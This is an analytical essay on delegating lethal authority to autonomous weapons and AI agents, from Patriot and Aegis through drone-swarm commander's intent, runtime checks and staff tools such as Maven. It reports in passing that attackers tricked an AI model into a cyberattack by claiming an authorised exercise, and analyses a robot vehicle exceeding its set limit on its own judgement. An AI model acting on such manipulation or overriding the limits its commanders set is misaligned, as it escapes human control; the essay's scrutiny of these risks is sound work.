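A simple calculation helps to show when delegation makes sense. Let q be the share of tracks, the objects a radar is following, that are real threats. Delegation to a machine is worthwhile if

q × b × L > (1 − q) × e × W

Here b is how much waiting for a person lowers the chance of interception, and L is the harm from a missed interception. The share of harmless tracks the machine fires at, minus the share a person would fire at, is e, and W is the harm from a wrongful shootdown.

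Suppose that waiting for a human lowers the chance of interception by 25 percentage points, and that the machine wrongly fires at 2% of harmless tracks while a person with time to check them fires at none. Suppose also that every missed interception results in the loss of a ship, and that losing a ship is as bad as a wrongful shootdown, so L and W both equal 1. These invented numbers show how much depends on q.

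| Share of tracks that are threats (q) | Gain per track from delegating | Cost per track from delegating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.002 | Delegate |
| 0.074 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | Even |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.02 | Wait for a person |

In a raid where nine out of ten tracks are missiles, the benefit of delegation is more than 100 times the harm, but when only one track in a thousand is a threat, the harm is 80 times the benefit. The machine is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it would fire at about 20 harmless aircraft for every real threat because harmless aircraft are so much more common. With these numbers, the benefit equals the harm when about 7.4% of tracks are threats.

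The Patriot figures give an idea of q in a real war. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or individual flights. If each sortie counts as one track, q was about 0.0002. A machine that wrongly fired on 2% of those flights would have attacked friendly aircraft about 820 times.

Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Even this much lower rate may have been too high. If waiting for a person had lowered the interception rate by 25 percentage points, delegation would have stopped about two more of the nine missiles, but two friendly aircraft would have been lost. That is roughly an even trade if a missile getting through does as much harm as losing an aircraft. It may do more, since a missile that hits a crowded base can kill far more people than were in those two aircraft. The comparison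 is also rough because Patriot crews were involved in the firing, and because many flights never came near a battery while others passed several.

Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point too. If a hurried person would wrongly fire at 1% of harmless tracks, the machine's error rate is only one percentage point higher, and delegation is better once q exceeds about 3.8%. If people under pressure wrongly fire more often than the machine, delegation is better at any q. But if a wrongful shootdown is ten times as bad as a lost ship, perhaps because the aircraft might be an airliner, q has to exceed 44%. In nuclear pre-delegation, where one wrongful launch could start a nuclear war, W may be too large for the calculation to be much use.

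The benefit of speed, b, also varies. A captain with a minute to spare against a slow missile loses almost nothing by checking, so b is close to zero and automatic fire offers little. If a faster missile leaves only three seconds, b is much larger.

### Changing the authority as conditions change

These quantities can change within an hour. When a raid begins, friendly aircraft may leave and missiles appear, raising q. When friendly bombers return, q falls. A failure in the identification system raises e. A fixed grant of authority will therefore be too loose at some times and too tight at others, so a commander needs a quick way to change it.

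In American air defence, the area commander sets the conditions and can delegate the power to set weapons control status to regional, sector or tactical commanders, according to the U.S. Air Force. When an air battle intensifies, the U.S. Army allows commanders to delegate the decision to engage as far down as the leader of an Avenger team. *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a column in The Cipher Brief, argues that commanders also keep responsibility when they hand control of an area to a machine.

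Headquarters knows which friendly aircraft are due back and where airliners fly, so it can judge q better than the crew can. The crew can see how fast a particular object is approaching and whether its own equipment is working. It therefore makes sense for headquarters to set the limits on the authority to fire hours ahead and for the ship or battery to adjust within them.

It also makes sense to make authority to fire easier to tighten than to loosen. The Army has a similar rule for air raid warnings, which subordinate air defence commanders may raise but not lower. Being too alert is the cautious mistake with warnings, but when friendly aircraft are about, the cautious mistake is to hold fire. Any crew member who sees a problem should therefore be able to suspend automatic fire, while only a named officer should be able to turn it on. During a heavy missile attack, though, suspending automatic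 fire can lose the ship, so crews need to practise turning it back on quickly.

### Why ship defence is a special case

The long service of Phalanx and Aegis may not show that other weapons could safely receive the same authority, because ship defence has advantages that other uses may lack. The ship's crew knows the surrounding area and can watch the system work. When an object flies straight at the ship, very low and very fast, its path and speed are evidence that it is attacking. If the crew does nothing, the attack will be over within seconds, so waiting is dangerous.

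A weapon that searches for targets has few of these advantages. A parked lorry is not attacking anyone, and its shape may be the only evidence of what it is. The weapon may be far from any human supervisor and may arrive after the situation has changed. Waiting is often less risky too, because a target that is not attacking may still be there in ten minutes, although a mobile missile launcher may not.

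The United States faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack any object that matched its library of approved targets. Work reports that LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

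Suppose a weapon's search area contains two launchers and 200 lorries, and the weapon mistakes 2% of lorries for launchers. It would wrongly identify four lorries, twice the number of real targets. Doubling the area would probably double the number of lorries but might not add any launchers.

However, the safety of delegation depends on what a weapon could hit by mistake, not on whether it is fixed or defensive. During the Cold War, the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine built to attack. It sat on the sea floor and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, without anyone approving the individual attack. Work considers the risk of error extremely low because there were no civilian objects underwater, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

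An air-dropped weapon can come close to the same conditions if a person first chooses a small area full of military targets. In 2003 American aircraft used the CBU-105 against Iraqi forces. It releases 40 small warheads over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each warhead finds its own armoured vehicle. Because a person has chosen a particular group of vehicles, q is high before the warheads begin to search. A mobile weapon that searches for hours needs limits on place, time and target that still make sense when it arrives, and writing such limits for software agents and swarms is harder than drawing a circle around a ship. A data link on LOCAAS would have let an operator confirm the target, but it would have raised the cost, and the enemy could have tried to jam it.

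## Turning a commander's intent into limits a machine can apply

A stored rule such as "fire at anything low, fast and heading for the ship" covers one kind of event. A group of armed drones that spends two days at sea will face many kinds, and its commander cannot write a firing rule for each. Some officers and researchers therefore want to extend mission command to machines. People would state an operation's purpose and limits before the fight, and software agents (programs that choose their own series of actions towards a goal) would work out the rest. The proposals differ in how much they leave to the software and in what it should do when a limit conflicts with the purpose.

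### From a task list to a last order

In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, Corbett (2025), a US Army intelligence officer, makes one of the more cautious proposals. He would give drones mainly the key tasks from a commander's intent, because these are the easiest part to turn into instructions. In his fictional example for the Modern War Institute, jamming cuts off some reconnaissance drones soon after launch. They fly to a series of areas the unit chose beforehand and compare their camera footage with a ranked list of enemy equipment. A drone that finds a match estimates the equipment's coordinates, flies back towards the place where it lost contact until the link returns, and sends the location to its operator. The drone never has to fire, although its report will probably lead someone else to do so.

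David Petraeus, a retired US general, and his co-author Flanagan want whole formations to work this way. Their Foreign Affairs article, reposted on QOSHE as *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), describes groups of air, ground and sea drones, equivalent to a platoon or even a battalion, that coordinate with one another and choose among authorised actions when out of contact. The commander has to set boundaries, time limits, targets, prohibited actions and the conditions for calling off the mission, and say what the machines should do in unforeseen situations. For example, drones might attack enemy armoured vehicles moving along a particular corridor, but need a person to confirm any attack within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

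Petraeus and Flanagan would leave people to judge when to escalate and whether a strike serves political objectives. This is hard to reconcile with formations that keep attacking while out of contact, since nobody can judge those strikes one by one. The commander would have to make the political judgement for all the strikes before launch. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge that such autonomy exists only in an early form. In the Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first offensive fought entirely with uncrewed systems, human pilots watched shared video and coordinated the machines by hand.

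James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He imagines a war directed by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at every cognitive task. Humans would still decide whether to start the war, but Lacey expects any side that keeps humans in the loop to lose. The commander's intent would therefore be the only order the commander gives the system, and it would probably run to tens of thousands of pages.

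Agents at every level would carry the commander's intent, and higher-level agents could override lower ones. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 drones attacking the first, agents could reassign the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were very heavy, higher-level agents might abandon operations there for better opportunities elsewhere. Lacey offers this as an example of good allocation of forces, but giving up the Taiwan Strait could be the most important political decision of the war.

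The length is also a problem. The US Army wants an intent that soldiers two levels down can remember. An officer reading at two minutes a page would need about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to read 20,000 pages once. The commander would be responsible for a document that no one person on the staff knew well. Lacey makes it so long because he expects the machines to pursue the intent without any moral concern that the staff hasn't written in. Older war plans did not have to spell out every such concern, because planners trusted human commanders to act decently.

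### Which parts of mission command a machine can manage

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons. They take the older phrase to mean that an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. They argue that constant oversight gives up much of the benefit of autonomy and depends on a radio link that the enemy can attack. Devitt had used "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different scheme, in which commanders write "advance control directives" modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Each directive sets out bounded actions for a machine across a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would instead give the machine the commander's intent and let it choose actions that fit.

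They also revise a 2020 assessment by Bunker of which principles of mission command apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
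| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The revisions rely heavily on a fictional story. A robot vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to ask the commander before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative.

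It probably is for an ambulance, but a weapon that relaxed a limit because it obstructed the mission could carry out an attack that nobody had authorised. An intent for weapons therefore has to separate preferences, which the software may trade against one another, from prohibitions, which it may not. The "yes" for shared understanding also looks generous, since the same authors say nobody has yet formalised, measured or even defined what a machine understands.

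Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, worry that a person who approves only the final strike may have few real choices left, because the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Writing for Breaking Defense, they propose building the commander's preferences into every step. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), running from things that should change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission, to quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. In the simplest reading, S(f) = W(f) × A(f). With a weight of 1 on the slow part and 0.3 on the fast part, a drone would keep to its mission and respond only weakly to a sudden opportunity.

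Weights suit preferences better than prohibitions, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. If a program gains 100 points for sinking a landing ship and loses 60 when a civilian vessel is close enough to be damaged, it will attack, because it still gains 40 points. Annett and Giordano also include constraints, which a weapon would need. They are also exploring fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that control can shift by degrees between person and machine. But firing is all or nothing, so someone still has to decide how likely it must be that a target is a warship before a drone fires. Their article reports no test results.

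### A worked example

Suppose an enemy fleet is preparing to cross a strait from east to west, and the defender has 40 explosive drone boats in four groups of ten. The defending commander writes this intent:

"Stop the enemy landing force from crossing the strait before our reinforcements arrive on Thursday evening. Keep the strait open to civilian ships, and do not attack the enemy coast."

Deveraux (2026) calls this kind of task terrain denial and discusses it as one of three missions for autonomous weapons. The first step in turning the intent into settings is to sort its words into categories. *From Intent to Infrastructure* (2026) describes a language model that does this for communications networks, dividing a plain-language request into tasks, limits, surroundings and priorities. The engineer's request in that example already contains the numbers, such as a 2 km by 2 km search area,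 but the commander's intent contains only a deadline, so the staff has to supply the rest.

| Setting | What the staff writes |
|---|---|
| Area | A box 30 km long and 15 km wide along the middle of the strait, 8 km from the enemy coast |
| Time window | 06:00 on Tuesday to 18:00 on Thursday |
| Permitted targets | Landing ships, and warships within 3 km of one |
| Identification | Camera and radar must each give at least 98% confidence |
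| Maximum attacks | Twelve, three for each group |
| Needs a person | Any attack with a vessel that is not a permitted target within 1 km, and any attack beyond the maximum |
| Lost link | Attack only landing ships, for up to two hours. After that, stop attacking, keep watching and return to where the link last worked. Hold fire whenever the rules require a person |

The area comes fairly directly from the wish to spare the enemy coast, but the identification threshold does not come from the intent. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not set a percentage. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) applies this duty to machines that select targets.

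Suppose that 300 civilian ships pass through during the window and that the camera, at this setting, mistakes 2% of them for permitted targets. A drone that relied on the camera alone would misidentify about six. If the radar is also wrong 2% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, both will be wrong about the same ship only 0.04% of the time. The chance that this happens with any of the 300 ships is about one in nine. However, requiring both sensors to agree also makes the drone miss more landing ships. If each sensor recognises 90% of them, the two together recognise only 81%.

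The maximum number of attacks limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If the software mistakes other ships for landing ships, it stops after 12 attacks instead of using all 40 boats. But a shared limit works only while the groups can communicate. If four isolated groups each applied the limit of 12 separately, they could make up to 48 attacks if they had enough boats. The staff avoids this by giving each group a limit of three. The drawback is that if the whole enemy fleet comes through one group's area, that group will stop after three attacks while the other groups still have nine left.

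The commander may disagree with some of these choices and so needs to see them before launch. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle repeats its orders to the commander, as a human subordinate would. Some existing software leaves even more to people. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*, the defence company Anduril's Lattice breaks an operator's intent into tasks for a team of uncrewed systems, but it only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force. This is safer but of little use to a boat that has lost its link.

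### The ferry

On Wednesday morning a car ferry enters the box, heading west with 400 people who were stranded abroad when the fighting began. The staff did not allow for ferries because the regular service had stopped. The captain has switched off the ship's transponder for fear of attack. The ferry has a flat bow and a vehicle ramp, and both camera and radar classify it as a landing ship with 98% confidence. No other vessel is within a kilometre, so no rule requires a human decision. A drone boat attacks the ferry, and the attack breaks none of the limits the staff wrote.

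The calculation of one chance in nine was wrong because it assumed that the two sensors' errors were unrelated, when in this case the same shape caused both. The missing condition is easy to see afterwards, and the staff could add a rule requiring a person to approve any attack on a ship travelling alone.

The enemy might then send its landing ships across one at a time, a few kilometres apart, and jam the link so that no person could approve an attack. If the staff instead taught the software to recognise ferries and leave them alone, the enemy could put troops on ferries. A lieutenant in a patrol boat who was unsure about a ship could call its captain by radio, look for armoured vehicles on the deck, ask the harbour office or fire a warning shot. The drone boats can only attack or hold. Giving them milder actions, such as hailing a ship or blocking its path, might save more ferries than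 adding more conditions for an attack.

An intent could grow to Lacey's length in this way. Each new rule can also conflict with the old ones. If 20,000 pages held one rule each, there would be about 200 million pairs of rules. A computer can search these for plain contradictions, but it can't as easily find two sensible rules that together produce a foolish result.

The drones could also keep following the settings after they had stopped serving the purpose. A landing ship that has turned for home is still inside the box and on the list. It is a lawful target, but attacking it does nothing to stop the crossing and uses one of the group's three attacks. Similarly, if the reinforcements arrive a day early, the time window will leave the drones with authority to attack for another day, and if they arrive late, that authority will run out while the commander still needs it.

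Agents can also interfere with each other. Suppose the staff has added a rule that ships sailing alongside landing ships count as part of the landing force. One group of boats moves to keep the ferry away from the fighting. The ferry turns to avoid them and comes close to the enemy fleet, where a second group attacks it under the added rule. Both groups acted within their instructions. A higher agent with the power to override them could prevent this, as Lacey suggests, but only if it was in contact with both groups and had some reason to distinguish the ferry from the landing force.

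### The ceasefire

The boats lose their link at 13:30 on Wednesday, and a ceasefire begins at 14:00. The lost-link setting allows them to keep attacking landing ships until 15:30. An enemy landing ship that enters the box at 15:00 to collect the wounded meets every condition for attack, and sinking it could restart the war.

Supporters' main answer to this problem is to make the boats' authority to attack expire. If they could attack for only 20 minutes after losing contact, their authority would have ended at 13:50, ten minutes before the ceasefire. But an enemy who knew this could start jamming 20 minutes before its ships entered the box. At 15 knots the ships would need about 32 minutes to cross its 15 km width, so 52 minutes of jamming would get them through without an attack. With a two-hour limit, the enemy would have to jam for about two and a half hours, which gives the defender more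 time to find and destroy the jammer. Shortening the limit therefore reduces the risk of an attack after a ceasefire but makes the strait harder to defend. Better software on the boats will not remove this conflict, because a boat that has lost its link receives nothing.

The defender can reduce the problem by sending a recall signal over several independent channels. The boats would then need a way to distinguish a real recall from a fake one, since the enemy would want to send them home. People can also mistake real messages for fake ones. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought reports of his country's surrender were enemy tricks.

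Most crews would do better than Onoda. A crew without a radio might notice that the guns had gone quiet, or that the landing ship had its lights on and stretchers on deck, and hold fire until it found out why. The staff could write rules for lights and stretchers, but the enemy could imitate both. A human crew can also be fooled, but it can respond to a sign nobody listed and doubt its orders without being told to.

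### Enforcing the limits while the software runs

In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a separate mechanism should check each action an AI model tries to take, to make sure that it stays within its limits. The mechanism would sit outside the model, preferably tied to hardware that the model does not control. He points to a cyberattack on about 30 organisations in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. Foreign Policy (2026) likewise describes large language models as vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

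In his scheme, an agent may gather data or move by itself, because mistakes in those tasks do little harm and can be reversed. Before a high-stakes action, the system pauses for a fixed time and aborts if authority has not arrived by then. Its autonomy depends on what the action could harm, so a strike near protected civilian infrastructure needs a person's explicit approval. The mechanism has four possible outputs: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

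On the drone boats, such a check would stop an attack outside the box or a group's fourth attack, even if an enemy had corrupted the planning software. It would not save the ferry, because that attack was within the limits. It would also fail if it got a boat's position from a satellite signal the enemy had faked. Oktenli adds that a check on single actions misses harm that builds up over a sequence, as when the boats drove the ferry towards the fleet. A check that followed the whole sequence would need some model of the situation, which would make it more complicated and probably easier to fool.

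Aborting is a safe default only if nothing worse happens in the meantime. If Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle had stopped at the fallen tree to wait for permission, the soldier might have died. If the drone boats hold fire for as long as they are jammed, the landing force crosses.

In another Modern War Institute article, published in August, Oktenli considered how a machine should regain a permission it has lost. Suppose a boat may attack at 98% confidence, and its readings in successive seconds are 97%, 98%, 97% and 98%. Its permission would switch on and off, and an enemy could exploit this with timed bursts of jamming. Oktenli would remove permission at once but restore it slowly, for example only after 30 seconds of good readings or fresh input from an operator. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, to stop a thermostat from switching on and off around one temperature.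 He argues that this fits US policy, under which weapons should be designed to end an engagement or seek further operator input if they cannot complete it within their limits.

One objection is that the enemy will jam continuously and create a safe area for itself. Oktenli replies that full authority to fire does not defeat jamming either, and that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. A boat that may no longer attack can still track ships, move and relay data. This would help if a missile battery on the western shore could use the tracks, but tracking would not stop the landing ships if the boats were the only defence.

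### Rehearsal and testing

Lacey expects teams of people and AI to run thousands of simulations before a war and to keep revising the intent as forces change. This rehearsal should find many mistakes. If a situation comes up once in every 1,000 operations, 3,000 varied simulations have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, provided the simulator includes everything needed to produce it. For example, simulations might well reveal that drone boats can drive a ferry towards the enemy fleet, but only if the simulator includes ferries. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* makes the related objection that including people's decisions and the rules of engagement at the start may not be enough, given glitches, hallucinations and bias in the software that applies them.

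Layers of authority help most when each has different information. If every agent in Lacey's hierarchy works from the same intent, a condition missing from the bottom layer will also be missing from the top. A layer that includes a person who can telephone the government adds knowledge of the ceasefire, which another layer of software does not.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines, in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). According to Defense One (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted troops to command drones in plain language that states "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In November the Pentagon said it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances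 Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

*CommandSwarm* (2026) shows how checks can limit such a translator's mistakes. A program turns a spoken order into English text, and a safety filter rejects orders that are dangerous or outside the system's purpose. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions. A final check rejects any plan that uses an action missing from a fixed list, so the model cannot invent a new kind of attack. It can still combine permitted actions into a plan the commander did not mean, because the final check tests only whether the robots can run the plan.

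Language models know the written rules of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, many of them small or since superseded, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%. The models did well on subjects such as weapons control status and worse on questions that depended on intent, duty or moral responsibility. Newer models would probably score higher. But each question states the relevant facts and includes the right answer among three choices, while a drone boat has to work out for itself that the ship ahead is a ferry.

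*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to field conditions. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and checked whether the actions they recommended were lawful. The best commercial models mostly complied with the law, but models small enough to run on a drone recommended unlawful actions in up to nearly 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit modest hardware. Violations became rarer when models wrote out their reasoning first, but that takes time. These results are discouraging for machines that have lost contact, because they must rely on their onboard models and sensors while nobody can correct them.

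Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is more optimistic. He runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement to hunt for underpriced hardware within his stated intent, and he reports that they learned to follow it after he had failed and refined his instructions. Because agents' abilities are so uneven, he wants armed forces to qualify them task by task, with the commander owning every authority and risk. In the records of the evaluator METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen a lieutenant do a hard job can usually trust that lieutenant with an easier one, but cannot assume the same of an agent. A drone boat that had qualified against landing ships in clear weather would therefore need a separate test in fog.

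## AI tools that speed up the human staff

An armed force that will not let software decide when to fire can still use it to speed up the staff work before that decision. The software collects reports, works out which weapons could reach the target and drafts options, so the commander decides sooner. People still choose the target and the plan. The time saved depends on how much of the delay came from staff work.

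### What a staff does before the commander decides

Suppose a brigade receives an order to hold a river line. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the planning into four steps. The staff first analyses the mission to establish what the order requires, what it forbids and what forces the brigade has. It then develops several courses of action, such as defending the near bank or striking the enemy while they assemble on the far bank. Next it plays out each one against what the enemy might do. Finally, the commander chooses one. Throughout, intelligence officers study the ground, the weather and the enemy's strength, and try to predict the enemy's plan.

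Different tools suit different steps. A language model can pull the tasks out of a long order from above, image recognition can find the enemy's vehicles, and simulations can play one plan against another. Park and colleagues propose a system that would combine such tools, but they have not tested one, and they point out that secrecy makes it hard to judge how good existing systems are. They also warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's plan undermines everything the staff builds on it. Working faster does not help a staff that expects the attack at the wrong crossing.

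### The Maven Smart System

The best known of these tools is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem by citing the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

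Maven puts many sources of information on one map, and in 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 of them. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in drone and satellite pictures, and a person checks the label. The user can select a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

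Much of the time saved comes from speeding up clerical work like this. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software cut the gathering in a 100-minute job from 97 minutes to ten, the job would take 13 minutes, with the analysis still taking three.

CSIS also quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. A cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, and the smaller cell probably depended on people elsewhere who supplied and maintained the data. The hundredfold difference may therefore overstate the savings in staff, though even a cell of 200 would be a tenth of the old size.

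Newer versions include language models, which let an officer question the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for courses of action. These models have also made headquarters dependent on a supplier. Anthropic provided the language model in Maven until a contract dispute in 2026, when the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of it. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove its model from their Pentagon work. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that switching to other models was difficult because the department had relied on a single vendor. A headquarters that has cut staff because of the software will find such a change harder than one that still has enough people to do the work by hand.

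In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, meaning a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior official who suspected that the rush had left security flaws. During the war with Iran, the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

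On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to its whole force, including reserves. It had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). This could reduce the delay and distortion described in the Corps's own manual, because a general who can open the platoon's original report need not wait for each headquarters in between to rewrite it.

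NATO chose Maven for its operational headquarters in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO (2026) announced that its version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has clearance to run on the classified network. It can use models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO is less exposed to a dispute with one of them.

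Officers have been slower to adapt. In March Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's headquarters, told Janes (2026) that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do for it. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals had accepted the system but that many of his fellow mid-level officers preferred to keep using PowerPoint. Some of their caution may be useful, since they will have to notice when the software is wrong.

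Other forces are building their own tools. Ukraine has Delta, a shared battlefield map. The French Army has Berthier, a language model for staff officers, according to Ruitenberg (2026) in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*.

### Next Generation Command and Control

A division in the field may lack the computing power and good connections that a large headquarters usually has. The U.S. Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to give divisions similar help while they move and disperse. NGC2 combines radios, computers and applications with a common data layer, which lets programs from different companies use the same information. The Army chose Anduril to lead work on the data layer in June 2026, and in October awarded it a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B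 over five years*). The first new user is I Corps, whose units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart.

*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes trials in Colorado in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to sort through sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviewed the information and decided whether to order artillery fire. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, said that storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

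The Army tested NGC2 with a whole division in July 2026, in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert that involved about 10,000 people and 90 technologies. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized", according to Military Times (2026). Lawrence reports that some hardware worked so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and that a new set of drones was not connected to the system. These are ordinary problems for a prototype, but they mean a staff still has to practise working without NGC2.

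Army leaders describe the purpose of NGC2 differently. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) quotes General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, as saying that NGC2 "does not replace what a commander has always had to do". In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an announcement at the end of the desert exercise, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. Driscoll's sequence leaves out the decision, which LaNeve wants to keep for the commander.

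### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has published some of the few numbers on how much faster software can be. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments bring software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, covered the fairly narrow task of choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Six teams from companies and one from the military watched crews work unaided, built tools to help them and then compared performance with and without the tools. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). After only two weeks of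 development, they were about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and staff would have to identify them. A person who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20.

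In DASH 3, held in September 2025, teams had the harder task of producing courses of action, each a sequence of steps with supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and risks. As noted earlier, the software took under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The U.S. Air Force also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", which would mean they took nearly two minutes, so the exact gain in speed is unclear.

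The Air Force ran the experiment and also judged which plans were viable. Neither its account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* states the criteria for viability, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many participants, scenarios and plans there were. Small samples can mislead. If people produced 25 independent plans and 12 were viable, the margin of error on that 48% would be about 20 percentage points either way. With 250 plans, it would be about six points.

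The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Breaking Defense reports that most of the human participants had trained for air operations, but the problems included unfamiliar tasks such as protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and had an hour to solve the problems, using unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the organisers deliberately put people under stress.

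The software received the same documents, but the company with the 97% score had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

An experienced crew doing familiar work would probably have scored better than 48%. But crews in wartime face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and Ohlund observed that people forgot details that the best tools retained. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that software can help a hurried crew absorb new information, and weaker evidence that it plans better than experts.

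The tools also did not produce finished plans. Ohlund said none was ready for operational use, and his team counts drafting courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If a tool produces such a draft in one minute and a crew needs four more to complete it, planning takes five minutes.

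### Smaller staffs

If software does much of the staff's work, a headquarters might need fewer people. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study for CSIS by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that the present American staff, with its separate specialist sections, descends from Napoleon's and is now too slow. The study compares three replacements built around AI agents.

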